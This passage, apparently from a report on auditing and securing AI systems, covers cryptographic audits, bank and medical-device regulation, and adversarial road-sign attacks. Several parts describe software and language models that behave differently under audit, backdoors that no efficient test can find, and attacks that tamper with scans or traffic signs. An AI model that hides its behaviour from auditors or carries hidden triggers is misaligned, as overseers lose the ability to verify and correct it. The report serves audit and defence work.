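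**Secure multiparty computation** splits each secret number into random-looking shares and gives them to different servers. Suppose all arithmetic wraps around at 100, like a clock with 100 hours. The provider splits a parameter of 7 into 62 and 45, which add up to 107, or 7 on the clock. The auditor splits an input of 5 into 81 and 24. One server adds 62 and 81 to get 43, and the other adds 45 and 24 to get 69. The two results add up to 112, or 12 on the clock, which is 7 + 5, yet neither server receives the 7 or the 5.

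Addition is easy, but the servers have to exchange messages to multiply, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every piece of text. In 2023, the PUMA system needed about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. Later systems are faster, but the method still suits small models best, such as one that calculates a credit score from 30 facts.

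A **zero-knowledge proof** lets the provider prove a statement without revealing the secret behind it. Here, the provider proves that the model it committed to earlier turns a given input into a given output. The provider's software translates the model's calculation into equations between polynomials, and if the calculation is false, two polynomials that should be equal will differ. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is about a billion (2³⁰) and the checker picks a random point from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, a false calculation passes the check with a probability of at most 2³⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁹⁸, which is effectively zero.

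Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype that produces such proofs. They are meant to show that a response came from the model the developer claims, not from a cheaper substitute or an attacker. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the software is open source and has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. That is far too much for every response but could be practical for a sample.

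| Arrangement | What the auditor learns | What stays hidden | Whom they must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Whatever the provider opens up, including staff's answers | Anything the auditor may not take away or publish | The auditor's staff to keep secrets; the provider to show the real files | Weeks of specialists' time |
| Research interface | Results of permitted tests on the internals | Parameters, if the limits work | The provider, to run the tests on the real model | Building the interface and reviewing requests |
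| Trusted hardware | Results of an agreed program, and which software ran | Parameters from the auditor; tests from the provider | The chip maker, and whoever can touch the machine | Under 7% in the 2024 measurements |
| Multiparty computation | Only the agreed result | Parameters from the auditor; tests from the provider | The servers' operators, not to combine their shares | About five minutes per token in 2023 |
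| Zero-knowledge proof | That a committed model gave this output | Parameters | The proof software and its mathematics | 70 to 95 times overhead |

Only on-site review gives the auditor much chance of finding something unexpected, because the auditor can follow up a strange file or ask an engineer why a test stopped early. With the cryptographic methods, the auditor gets the answer to a question both sides chose in advance, so these methods are better for confirming an audit's results later than for replacing the audit.

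### Is the model in use the one the auditor tested?

Suppose the twelve ambulance services jointly hire an auditor to test whether the dispatch software resists manipulation before they install a new version. Later, they also want to know whether the company has quietly replaced the model with a cheaper one.

1. The company commits to the model. It picks a random 32-byte number r and publishes C = H(r ‖ model), the fingerprint of r and the model file joined together. This ties the company to that file without revealing it. It publishes another fingerprint for everything around the model, including the written instructions, the fixed rule about breathing and the treatment guidelines.
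2. The auditor chooses the tests only after the company has published both fingerprints, so the company can't adjust the model to suit them. The ambulance services draw 2,000 of last year's calls at random, and the auditor adds a series of attacks.
3. The auditor visits the company. On an isolated machine, the company shows r and the files. The auditor recalculates both fingerprints with their own tool, because the company's tool could display any number it liked, and then runs the tests on those files.
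4. The auditor signs a report that contains the fingerprints, the results and a description of the access. The model never leaves the building.
5. Once the software is in use, it logs every ranking. Each hour the company sends the log's root to the ambulance services, which prevents it from changing old records unnoticed.
6. A month later, the auditor picks 300 of the month's 300,000 rankings at random. For each one, the company must produce a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model turned this transcript into this priority.

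If the company had used a cheaper model for 1% of calls, the auditor would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching it by checking 300 calls. With FlashProve's overhead, the 300 proofs would take as much computing as 21,000 to 28,500 ordinary rankings, adding 7% to 9.5% to the month's total. The company can't prepare honest answers only for the calls the auditor will check, because the auditor chooses them after the log is fixed.

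This example assumes that a tool like FlashProve works for the company's model. Real proof systems also use a more elaborate commitment than a hash. If the company couldn't produce such proofs, the auditor could return to check the running model's fingerprint, or the control rooms could use trusted hardware that attests to the fingerprint whenever the software starts.

### How a perfect match can mislead

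The fingerprints could match and all 300 proofs be valid, and the ambulance services could still have bad software.

A system may behave differently under audit. From 2015, investigators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Cars on the road and in the laboratory had the same software, so its fingerprint would have matched. Dispatch software could similarly recognise an account called "audit", or calls that arrive at exactly one-minute intervals. A language model may detect such clues even if no programmer intended it to.

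The auditor should therefore make tests look like real calls, and include some in normal operation if the control rooms can do so without dispatching ambulances to them. White-box access also helps, but for some kinds of model, even an auditor with all the parameters can't detect a backdoor planted by whoever trained it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in 2022 under standard cryptographic assumptions, and also proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient black-box test will find. If the developer might be dishonest, the auditor needs evidence about how the company trained the model as well as the finished model.

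An unrepresentative test set can mislead even if nobody is dishonest. For example, the software might wrongly rank 2% of calls from fluent speakers of the local language and 20% of calls from less fluent speakers. If less fluent speakers make only 1% of the test calls, the measured error rate is about 2.2%. In a city where they make 15% of calls, the real rate is 4.7%. A zero-knowledge proof of the 2.2% figure would be mathematically valid but useless to that city. The problem is worse if the provider picks the test set and keeps it secret, because nobody else can see what is missing.

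The company could also leave the model alone and change the guidelines it consults, which is why the worked example needs the other fingerprint.

### Attacking banks that are open for business

In threat-led penetration testing, skilled testers try to break into a bank's live systems using the methods of criminals or spies who might plausibly target that bank. DORA, the EU's digital resilience law for finance, generally requires the firms that authorities select to undergo this testing at least every three years.

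A specialist company first studies who might attack the bank and how. The bank proposes which critical functions to test, and the authority approves the choice. The testers then attack for at least twelve weeks. Only a small control team at the bank knows about the test, so the staff who defend the systems respond as they would to a real intrusion. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them limited help, such as a login, to find out what an attacker who got that far could do. Afterwards, the testers and the defending staff review the attack together.

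The full findings would show attackers how to break in, so few people see them. The authority receives a summary of the findings and the bank's plan for fixing them, and issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly. Authorities in other EU countries can rely on the attestation instead of demanding another test. Testers must carry insurance, and their contracts must require them to handle and destroy results safely.

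This arrangement deals well with the Volkswagen problem, because the defenders don't know that a test is under way and the systems receive no signal of one. The bank pays the testers, which could make them lenient, but the authority follows the test and can refuse the attestation. However, customers learn almost nothing. The Bank of England, which runs a similar scheme called CBEST, partly solves this by publishing common weaknesses without naming the firms.

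A bank could pass the test without anyone having attacked its AI model, unless the control team and the authority include the model in the plan. Testers who want to move money will usually look for the easiest route, which may be a stolen password rather than a poisoned credit-scoring model. Three years is also a long time for a model that changes every few months.

### METR at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment went deeper than a bank supervisor's summary, but Anthropic kept control of what the public could see. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR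 took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. But according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

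Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the information was that it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable argument, because if the finding is that AI research is speeding up dangerously, publishing the methods behind the speed-up could make the danger worse. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some safety information could help malicious actors, and presents deep access for evaluators as a way for the company to be accountable without publishing everything.

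The arrangement also partly protected METR's freedom to report its findings. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Access did not stop METR from criticizing Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

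That review also shows why outsiders want to see more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. The two versions don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the public one would have been much more confident that the speed-up was below 2.

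A UK House of Commons committee asked for the full assessment. On 4 December Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that reasons for not publishing something do not justify refusing to show it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

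Byrne has the stronger argument on this point. Anthropic had already shown the material to METR, so it accepts that outsiders can keep it secret. The company could fairly object that a committee's members and staff may be less able to protect documents than a specialist evaluator, but having them read the documents on site, as with police documentation under Article 78, would meet much of that concern. Anthropic's argument is stronger against publication, but it is weakened because the company alone decided what to redact. An independent person could have judged whether each passage would help a competitor.

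The AI Act would not have settled this dispute, because Article 74 covers high-risk AI systems and METR was studying how fast a company's research was moving. The provider of the scan software, by contrast, could not redact the parts of the file that an authority needs.

### Six American companies hire auditors

More arrangements like METR's may follow. Under the White House's September 2026 accord on AI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that all six had agreed to hire one by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and has no deadline for the auditors to finish.

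Anthropic has a head start because it was already working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture in October. The companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor who starts work in December will at first have no agreed standards to audit against.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work. Her question is still a good one, because a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a few weeks of black-box tests. To judge what the new audits are worth, the public will need to know which version of the system each auditor examined, how much access they had, and who decided what to leave out of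 the report.

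## How are security and regulation combined in medical devices?

Medical device regulators treat cybersecurity as part of patient safety, so a manufacturer must show how it protects a device before selling it and must keep protecting it afterwards. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence. In the EU, a notified body reviews it under device law and, from August 2028, also under the AI Act. Both systems let manufacturers fix ordinary software flaws quickly. Flaws in an AI model are harder to handle, because retraining the model may also change which patients it classifies as healthy or sick.

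### What US law requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to "cyber devices", which include software, can connect to the internet and have features that attackers could exploit. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), non-binding guidance issued in February, counts even a USB port used only for servicing as the ability to connect. The scan company's software receives images over hospital networks, so it would qualify.

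A manufacturer applying to sell a cyber device must provide:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will handle and disclose flaws that outsiders report
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, such as update servers, are secure
- a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a list of the software components in the device.

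Weak security can keep a medical device off the US market. Many devices are cleared for sale through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If a new hospital alarm system lacks the encryption it needs against a recently discovered threat, the FDA may ask for more data and then decide that the system is not substantially equivalent.

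### The evidence the FDA expects

For the threat model, the FDA recommends assuming that an attacker controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay data. The scan company therefore can't dismiss image tampering by pointing out that hospitals have firewalls. It should also describe how one attack could harm many patients at once, for example if an intruder used the company's update server to send every hospital a corrupted model.

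The FDA accepts that nobody can calculate the probability of an attack from past incidents, so it asks manufacturers to assess exploitability, or how easily someone could use a weakness. Attack success rates are still useful for this assessment because they measure how well an attack works, not how often someone will try it.

The SBOM should be machine-readable. For each component, the FDA also wants to know whether the supplier still maintains it, when support ends and which vulnerabilities are already known. If researchers find a flaw in a library that decodes images, a hospital can search its SBOMs to quickly find which devices contain that library. An SBOM is less informative about AI, because a pre-trained image model might appear as a single entry, with nothing about its training data or whether anyone tested it for backdoors.

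Under the vulnerability plan, manufacturers must patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular, justified schedule, and critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The FDA recommends tracking the share of vulnerabilities patched, the time from discovery to patch, and the time from patch to installation. The last measure matters because a patch doesn't protect a device until the hospital installs it.

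Test evidence should cover malformed inputs and combinations of small flaws, and it should include penetration tests. The FDA asks who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, how long they worked and what they found. If an outside company did the testing, the manufacturer should submit the original report, which makes it harder to leave out unfavorable results.

Labelling gives hospitals the information they need to protect the device, such as details of its network connections, secure settings, SBOM, logs and end-of-support date. A manufacturer may transfer some risk to users this way, but only if those users have the relevant information and can act on it. For example, the scan company could ask a hospital's IT department to separate the scanners from the guest Wi-Fi, but it could not reasonably expect radiologists to spot altered pixels.

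### What AI adds

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that names data poisoning, evasion, model theft and data leakage as threats. It also covers attackers who deliberately make a model biased or cause its performance to drift. Under the draft, manufacturers should explain their controls against leakage and adapt their security tests to the AI component. The guidance largely overlaps with Article 15 of the AI Act, and neither sets a maximum attack success rate.

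The FDA's 2026 guidance fits AI less well where it covers changes to a device. It classes a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. This makes sense for a formula in conventional software, but retraining a model can also be this kind of change, and that is when poisoned images would reach the model.

If such a change needs a new submission, the manufacturer can send a shorter security file containing an SBOM, any changes to the vulnerability plan, and a description of current critical vulnerabilities and serious ones it has fixed. None of these would reveal a backdoor. The FDA still considers known security concerns whatever the change, so its reviewers can ask for more. The scan company should include its poisoning tests without waiting to be asked.

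### The European route

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation (MDR) requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also specify the IT security measures that hospitals need to run it safely. Software that informs diagnosis generally needs a notified body's approval, and this requirement also makes the scan software high-risk under the AI Act.

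Once the AI Act's duties apply, the MDR assessment will cover them too. Under the European Union amendments, that assessment includes the provider's quality management system and later surveillance of it. The company can therefore prepare one file in which the MDR risk analysis covers the risk of missing a collapsed lung and the AI Act analysis covers the attacks that could cause the device to miss it.

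Finding someone to assess the file may be harder. The amendments let suitable notified bodies that already assess devices check AI requirements too, but these bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this interim power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the AI duties apply to medical devices. The scan company should ask its notified body now whether it plans to apply, and whether the application will cover AI that processes images.

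Incident reporting is simpler than for the credit-scoring company, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to medical devices. If an attack on the scan software causes a serious injury, the company reports it under the MDR. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights.

### Will medical devices stay under the AI Act?

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR that would move medical devices into the group of products to which only a few AI Act provisions apply directly. Legislators made this change for machinery in July 2026 but not for medical devices. Article 15 will therefore apply directly to the scan software unless the MDR reform changes this.

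The reform was not yet final in early December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The full Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council agreed its own position on 8 December. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) reports that the Council's position would streamline the rules for devices that use AI, set minimum cybersecurity requirements and align the deadlines for reporting cyber incidents with the Cyber Resilience Act. It would also end routine five-year recertification for most devices. Negotiations can start once Parliament has adopted its position.

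Germany's association of testing organisations, the TÜV-Verband, objected the same day. Its *Medizinprodukte* warns of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements, and proposes lighter checks only for manufacturers with a proven record. The association's members earn money from testing, so they have an interest in keeping the checks, but their concern about AI is reasonable. Moving devices out of the AI Act's direct reach would make sense for security only if the replacement rules named poisoning and evasion, which the MDR does not, and took effect by August 2028.

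### How an altered scan could harm a patient

Suppose a young man with chest pain has a scan at 14:00 in a hospital that uses the scan company's software.

1. An attacker has connected a small computer to the cable between the scanner and the hospital's image archive. The hospital doesn't encrypt images on its internal network.
2. The attacker's computer recognises the patient's name and alters his scan before passing it on.
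3. The software finds no collapsed lung and puts the scan in the routine queue, behind 70 others.
4. A radiologist opens it at 21:00. Without the attack, this would have happened at 14:15.
5. If the attacker made only subtle changes designed to fool the software, the radiologist sees the collapsed lung, but almost seven hours late. If the attacker painted healthy tissue over it, the radiologist may miss it too, and the hospital may send the patient home.

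A collapsed lung can get worse until trapped air presses on the heart, so either version of the attack could kill him.

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the second kind of alteration on lung cancer. They trained a neural network to add or remove tumours in three-dimensional scans, then showed altered and genuine scans to three radiologists who did not know about the attack. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumours, and judged patients healthy in 94% of those with tumours removed. After learning of the attack, the radiologists read another 20 scans, half of them altered. They still accepted 60% of the fake tumours and missed 87% of the removals, although ten altered scans are too few for precise estimates. The attack also fooled a cancer-screening program every time.

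The attacker's access to scans in this experiment is realistic. With a hospital's permission, the researchers planted a small computer in its radiology department in about 30 seconds and intercepted scans. Image-generating models have improved greatly since 2019, so forging scans should now be easier.

Attackers have a less convincing motive to tamper with ordinary patients' scans. Someone with this access who wants money could instead use ransomware to lock the hospital's files, as in the hospital attacks that the FDA cites as warnings. Tampering makes more sense against a particular person, such as a politician, or for insurance fraud. The scan company should therefore treat tampering as a rare but serious threat, and expect attacks that make its software unavailable to be much more common.

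### Where to stop the attack

| Place | Controls | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | The scanner signs each image and the software checks the signature; encrypted connections; locked network sockets | An attacker who controls the scanner can sign altered images; old scanners may not support signing |
| Model | Training and testing with altered images; checks for unusual inputs; unreadable images go to the top of the queue | New kinds of alteration; a convincing forgery of a healthy lung |
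| Clinical workflow | A maximum wait for every scan; doctors can move a patient up because of symptoms; a repeat scan if image and symptoms disagree | Staff shortages; patients with mild symptoms |

Improving the model does little against a good forgery, because if the forged image shows a healthy lung, "no collapsed lung" is the correct reading. A digital signature would reveal the change, because the attacker's computer can't produce a valid one.

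The maximum wait probably gives the most protection for the effort. If the hospital guarantees that a radiologist will read every emergency scan within an hour, fooling the software can delay this patient by at most 45 minutes. The rule works against attacks nobody has thought of and limits the harm from the software's ordinary mistakes. But the company can't enforce it alone, so it should state the maximum wait in the instructions for use and have the software raise an alarm when a scan approaches the limit.

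### When a security fix changes the diagnosis

In the United States, the FDA usually does not need to review a change that only strengthens a medical device's security and does not otherwise affect the device. For example, a manufacturer can fix its image-decoding library, check that the software gives the same results on a fixed set of scans, and release the patch. New login methods, encryption algorithms, network connections or update mechanisms need more care, and if one of these changes requires a submission, the FDA expects the full security documentation.

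A weakness in the model is harder to fix. Suppose researchers publish an attack that makes the scan software miss collapsed lungs in 30% of attempts. The company retrains the model with examples of the attack, which cuts the attack's success rate to 2%. But the new model detects only 93% of collapsed lungs in unaltered scans, down from 95%.

If the hospitals see 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs a year, the fix causes about 20 more misses among them. It prevents 28 misses for every 100 patients attacked, so it would do more good than harm only if more than about 71 patients were attacked a year (20 ÷ 0.28). An urgent security fix could therefore leave patients worse off, which is a strong reason to have someone check it first.

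Waiting is also risky, because the published attack is available to anyone during the review. In the United States, the retrained model would probably need a new 510(k) submission. The FDA aims to decide on these within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. Meanwhile, Section 524B requires the company to patch critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible.

Under the EU's MDR, a notified body must approve changes to a certified device that could affect its safety or performance. The AI Act also requires a new conformity assessment if retraining the device's model is a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) limits to changes that the initial assessment did not foresee. Device software first sold before August 2028 is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly.

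### Getting changes approved in advance

US law offers a way to reduce the delay. Under section 515C of the same Act, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. It can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA recommends three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with acceptance criteria
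- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

The AI Act has a less formal equivalent, since a provider can have planned changes covered in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) states explicitly that such changes are not substantial modifications, but only for systems that keep learning after sale. A company that retrains its model itself and then releases a new version has to rely on the general definition in Article 3(23). It may still need approval under the MDR, so it should agree with its notified body which planned changes need another review.

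The table shows how this might work for the scan software. The answers are judgements, because regulators decide case by case.

| Security update | Could regulators approve it in advance? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a library without changing any results | Usually no approval needed | The diagnosis stays the same; the company updates the SBOM and keeps the test record |
| Return hospitals to the previous approved model | Yes | Regulators have already reviewed that version |
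| Retrain every three months on signed images from the same types of scanner | Yes | The company can fix the method, tests and limits beforehand |
| Retrain with examples of a known type of attack | Probably | The company can set a minimum detection rate for ordinary scans |
| Add a filter that rejects suspicious images | Only if the plan describes the filter and limits how many genuine scans it may reject | Patients whose scans it rejects may wait longer |
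| Replace the model with a new design to resist an unforeseen attack | Probably not | Nobody can assess a design that doesn't exist yet |

The company's plan should describe types of attack, such as small pixel changes, and set strict limits on how retraining may affect ordinary patients. If the plan listed only attacks already known on the day of approval, it would soon be out of date. The FDA would be unlikely to accept a plan that allowed "any retraining needed for security", because the company could then change the diagnosis without review. The plan could, for instance, require the new model to detect at least 94% of collapsed lungs overall and to perform no worse than the old one for children. The retrained model in the example, at 93%, would fail this test and need a full review.

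The company can still protect patients during that review. The FDA recommends considering compensating controls, which are measures outside the vulnerable part, when a manufacturer can't fully fix a device already on sale. Here, hospitals could shorten the maximum wait, accept only signed images or, if attacks have begun, stop using the software to order the queue. Radiologists would then prioritise scans by symptoms and arrival time, as they did before the software. The company should test this fallback before it sells the product, because a hospital that depends on the software may no longer have enough staff to work without it.

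## How are security and regulation combined in road vehicles?

In the EU and many other markets, an authority must certify how a carmaker manages cybersecurity and approve the security of each new model before the carmaker can sell it. The rules cover networks, encryption keys and software updates in detail but never mention machine learning, so they are poorly suited to attacks such as a sticker that makes a camera misread a road sign.

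### Approving the company and the vehicle

Type approval is the official permission to sell a vehicle model. An approval authority checks a sample of the model against technical rules, and the manufacturer may then sell any number of vehicles that match it. Many of these rules are UN regulations, and countries that apply the same regulation recognise each other's approvals. In the United States, manufacturers instead certify their own vehicles.

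UN Regulation 155 (R155) added cybersecurity to type approval. The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the vehicle security company VicOne.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires the manufacturer to have a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, meaning its processes and responsibilities for dealing with cyber risks. The system must cover testing, suppliers, monitoring of vehicles on the road and response to attacks. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the manufacturer stops meeting the requirements. These duties continue until no vehicle of the type is in operation. This end point is much clearer than the AI Act's "lifecycle", which the Act does not define.

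The manufacturer also needs approval for each vehicle type. It must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, protect the vehicle against the risks it finds, and test the protection. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer rated high. A risk that the manufacturer underrates may therefore get little outside scrutiny.

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats and matching mitigations. To counter forged radio messages, for example, the vehicle must verify that each message is authentic. The manufacturer must consider every threat on the list and any other relevant risk. If a listed mitigation is irrelevant or too weak, the manufacturer must find a better one.

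The manufacturer must report to the authority at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. This is slower than the 24-hour warning required by the Cyber Resilience Act, which doesn't apply to these vehicles. R155 calls for more frequent reports "if relevant" and for responses within a "reasonable timeframe", but doesn't specify a number of days for either.

### Software updates

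UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and has the same two parts. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update management system, and each vehicle type needs approval. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must work out whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer may need to get the approval extended first. An identification number called RXSWIN links the software in a car to its approval. The vehicle must reject tampered updates and, if an update fails, return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

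Attackers often use these maintenance routes. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examines ten published attacks on vehicle components. Seven involved a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked an encryption calculation.

A retrained camera model is also a software update. As with medical devices, a security fix can change what the product does, so the company has to check how the new model handles ordinary signs as well as altered ones.

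### Rating an altered road sign

A fourth imaginary company makes a car that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts its speed to match. Someone puts stickers on a 30 km/h sign outside a school so that the camera reads it as 80.

To prepare for R155, the company follows ISO/SAE 21434, a widely used engineering standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Its threat analysis and risk assessment has these steps:

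1. **Identify the asset.** The asset is the speed limit that the camera reports, and the property to protect is its integrity.
2. **Describe the damage and the threat.** The car accelerates to 80 and hits a child, because an attacker has altered the sign.
3. **Rate the impact.** The standard uses four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) and four levels from negligible to severe. Here the safety impact is severe and the privacy impact negligible.
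4. **Trace the attack path.** The attacker downloads a sign-recognition model, calculates a pattern that fools it, prints the pattern and sticks it on the sign at night.
5. **Rate the feasibility.** The company estimates how much effort the attack takes.
6. **Determine the risk.** Impact and feasibility together give a value from 1 to 5.
7. **Decide on treatment.** The company can avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

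The direction of an error affects its impact rating. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, analysed attacks on roadside equipment that sends speed limits to cars. They rated a falsely raised limit as more dangerous to people than a falsely lowered one, but the lowered limit as more disruptive.

Feasibility is harder to rate. The standard offers three example methods, and the most detailed adds up points for the effort an attack takes. A total of 0–13 means high feasibility, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table applies this scale to two invented attackers.

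| Factor | Attacker who develops the method | Attacker who copies a published method |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the car | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 28 (very low) | 5 (high) |

For a severe impact, the standard's example matrix gives a risk of 2 for the first attacker and 5 for the second. One publication can therefore raise the sticker's risk rating from near the bottom of the scale to the top, without any change to the car. The company should repeat the rating whenever researchers publish a new attack on cameras.

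The other two methods could hide the problem. One bases feasibility only on how close the attacker has to get, and rates it very low for any attack that needs physical access. The other multiplies four scores and counts any result up to 1.05 as very low. Breier and Hou show that an attack with physical access can't score above 0.91. It isn't clear whether putting a sticker on a sign counts as physical access, because the attacker touches the sign but never the car. An analyst who decides that it does will get a risk of 2, however weak the camera model is.

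In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rated a similar attack, in which a sticker on a vehicle makes the road look empty to the camera. They judged the impact high, the feasibility medium because the attacker has to get close, and the overall risk high. "High" seems a more sensible rating than "very low" for an attack that needs only a printer and a ladder.

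### Choosing controls and recording the evidence

The company's best control is probably a map check. If the camera reads 80 and the map gives 30, the car stays at 30 and alerts the driver. But if the car always obeyed the lower number, a different attacker could put up a poster beside a motorway that the camera reads as 5 km/h. The company can't always trust the map either, because roadworks often bring temporary limits. A better rule is that the car never speeds up because of the camera alone, and slows down gently when the camera and map disagree.

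Comparing sensors can also help, and Annex 5 recommends checking different sources of information against each other to guard against manipulated data. But the sources must be able to fail independently. Radar can show whether surrounding traffic is slowing down, while a second camera would record the same sticker as the first. Adding a different recognition model may not help much either. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes patterns that recognition models misidentify as road signs. In digital tests, the patterns fooled eight models 82.7% of the time on average, although the researchers had used only one of those models to design them.

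They also tested three filters that look for such patterns. The filter that stopped the most attacks still let 44% through, and it cut the recognition of genuine signs to 4%, so a car using it would miss nearly all speed limit signs.

The evidence goes into what the standard calls a cybersecurity case. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes this as an argument that the component is secure, supported by the documents from each step. For the altered sign, the case should contain the ratings and the reasons for them, the rule for resolving conflicts between camera and map, and results from driving past altered and unaltered signs at normal road speeds. It should also record the residual risk on roads where the map gives no speed limit. On those roads, the car could display the camera's reading but leave the speed to the driver.

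Breier and Hou propose rating a hardware component as resistant to an attack only once the required evidence exists. The company could apply the same rule to its camera model, rating it as undefended until testers have attacked it.

### Testing altered signs on real cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool a commercial system in a real car. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) then tested how widely such attacks work.

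The team tested four recent car models from best-selling US brands on two kinds of sign, stop signs and 25 mph limits. Only one car recognised both. The team reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the camera, and prepared each with two freely available recognition models because the cars' own software is secret. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in sunny weather, and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

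The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which targeted the same car's stop-sign recognition. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

One likely reason is that the cars remember signs. Wang and colleagues showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still remembered the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the camera might recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, independently, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. By contrast, the car has to recognise a false sign only once. Even if that attack works just 10% of the time at each moment, its chance of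 success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

An attack that failed in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63% for that combination. At 5 mph the camera also gets many more chances to recognise a sign than at normal speed, so the test probably made the attacks look weaker than they would be on the road.

Ma and colleagues later tested false signs on two commercial cars, driving past them ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of the runs. In a survey, only 21% of people mistook the patterns for real signs, so a driver might see only a strange advertisement. The results fit the idea that memory protects cars against hidden signs but makes false signs more dangerous.

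### Does a misread sign cause a crash?

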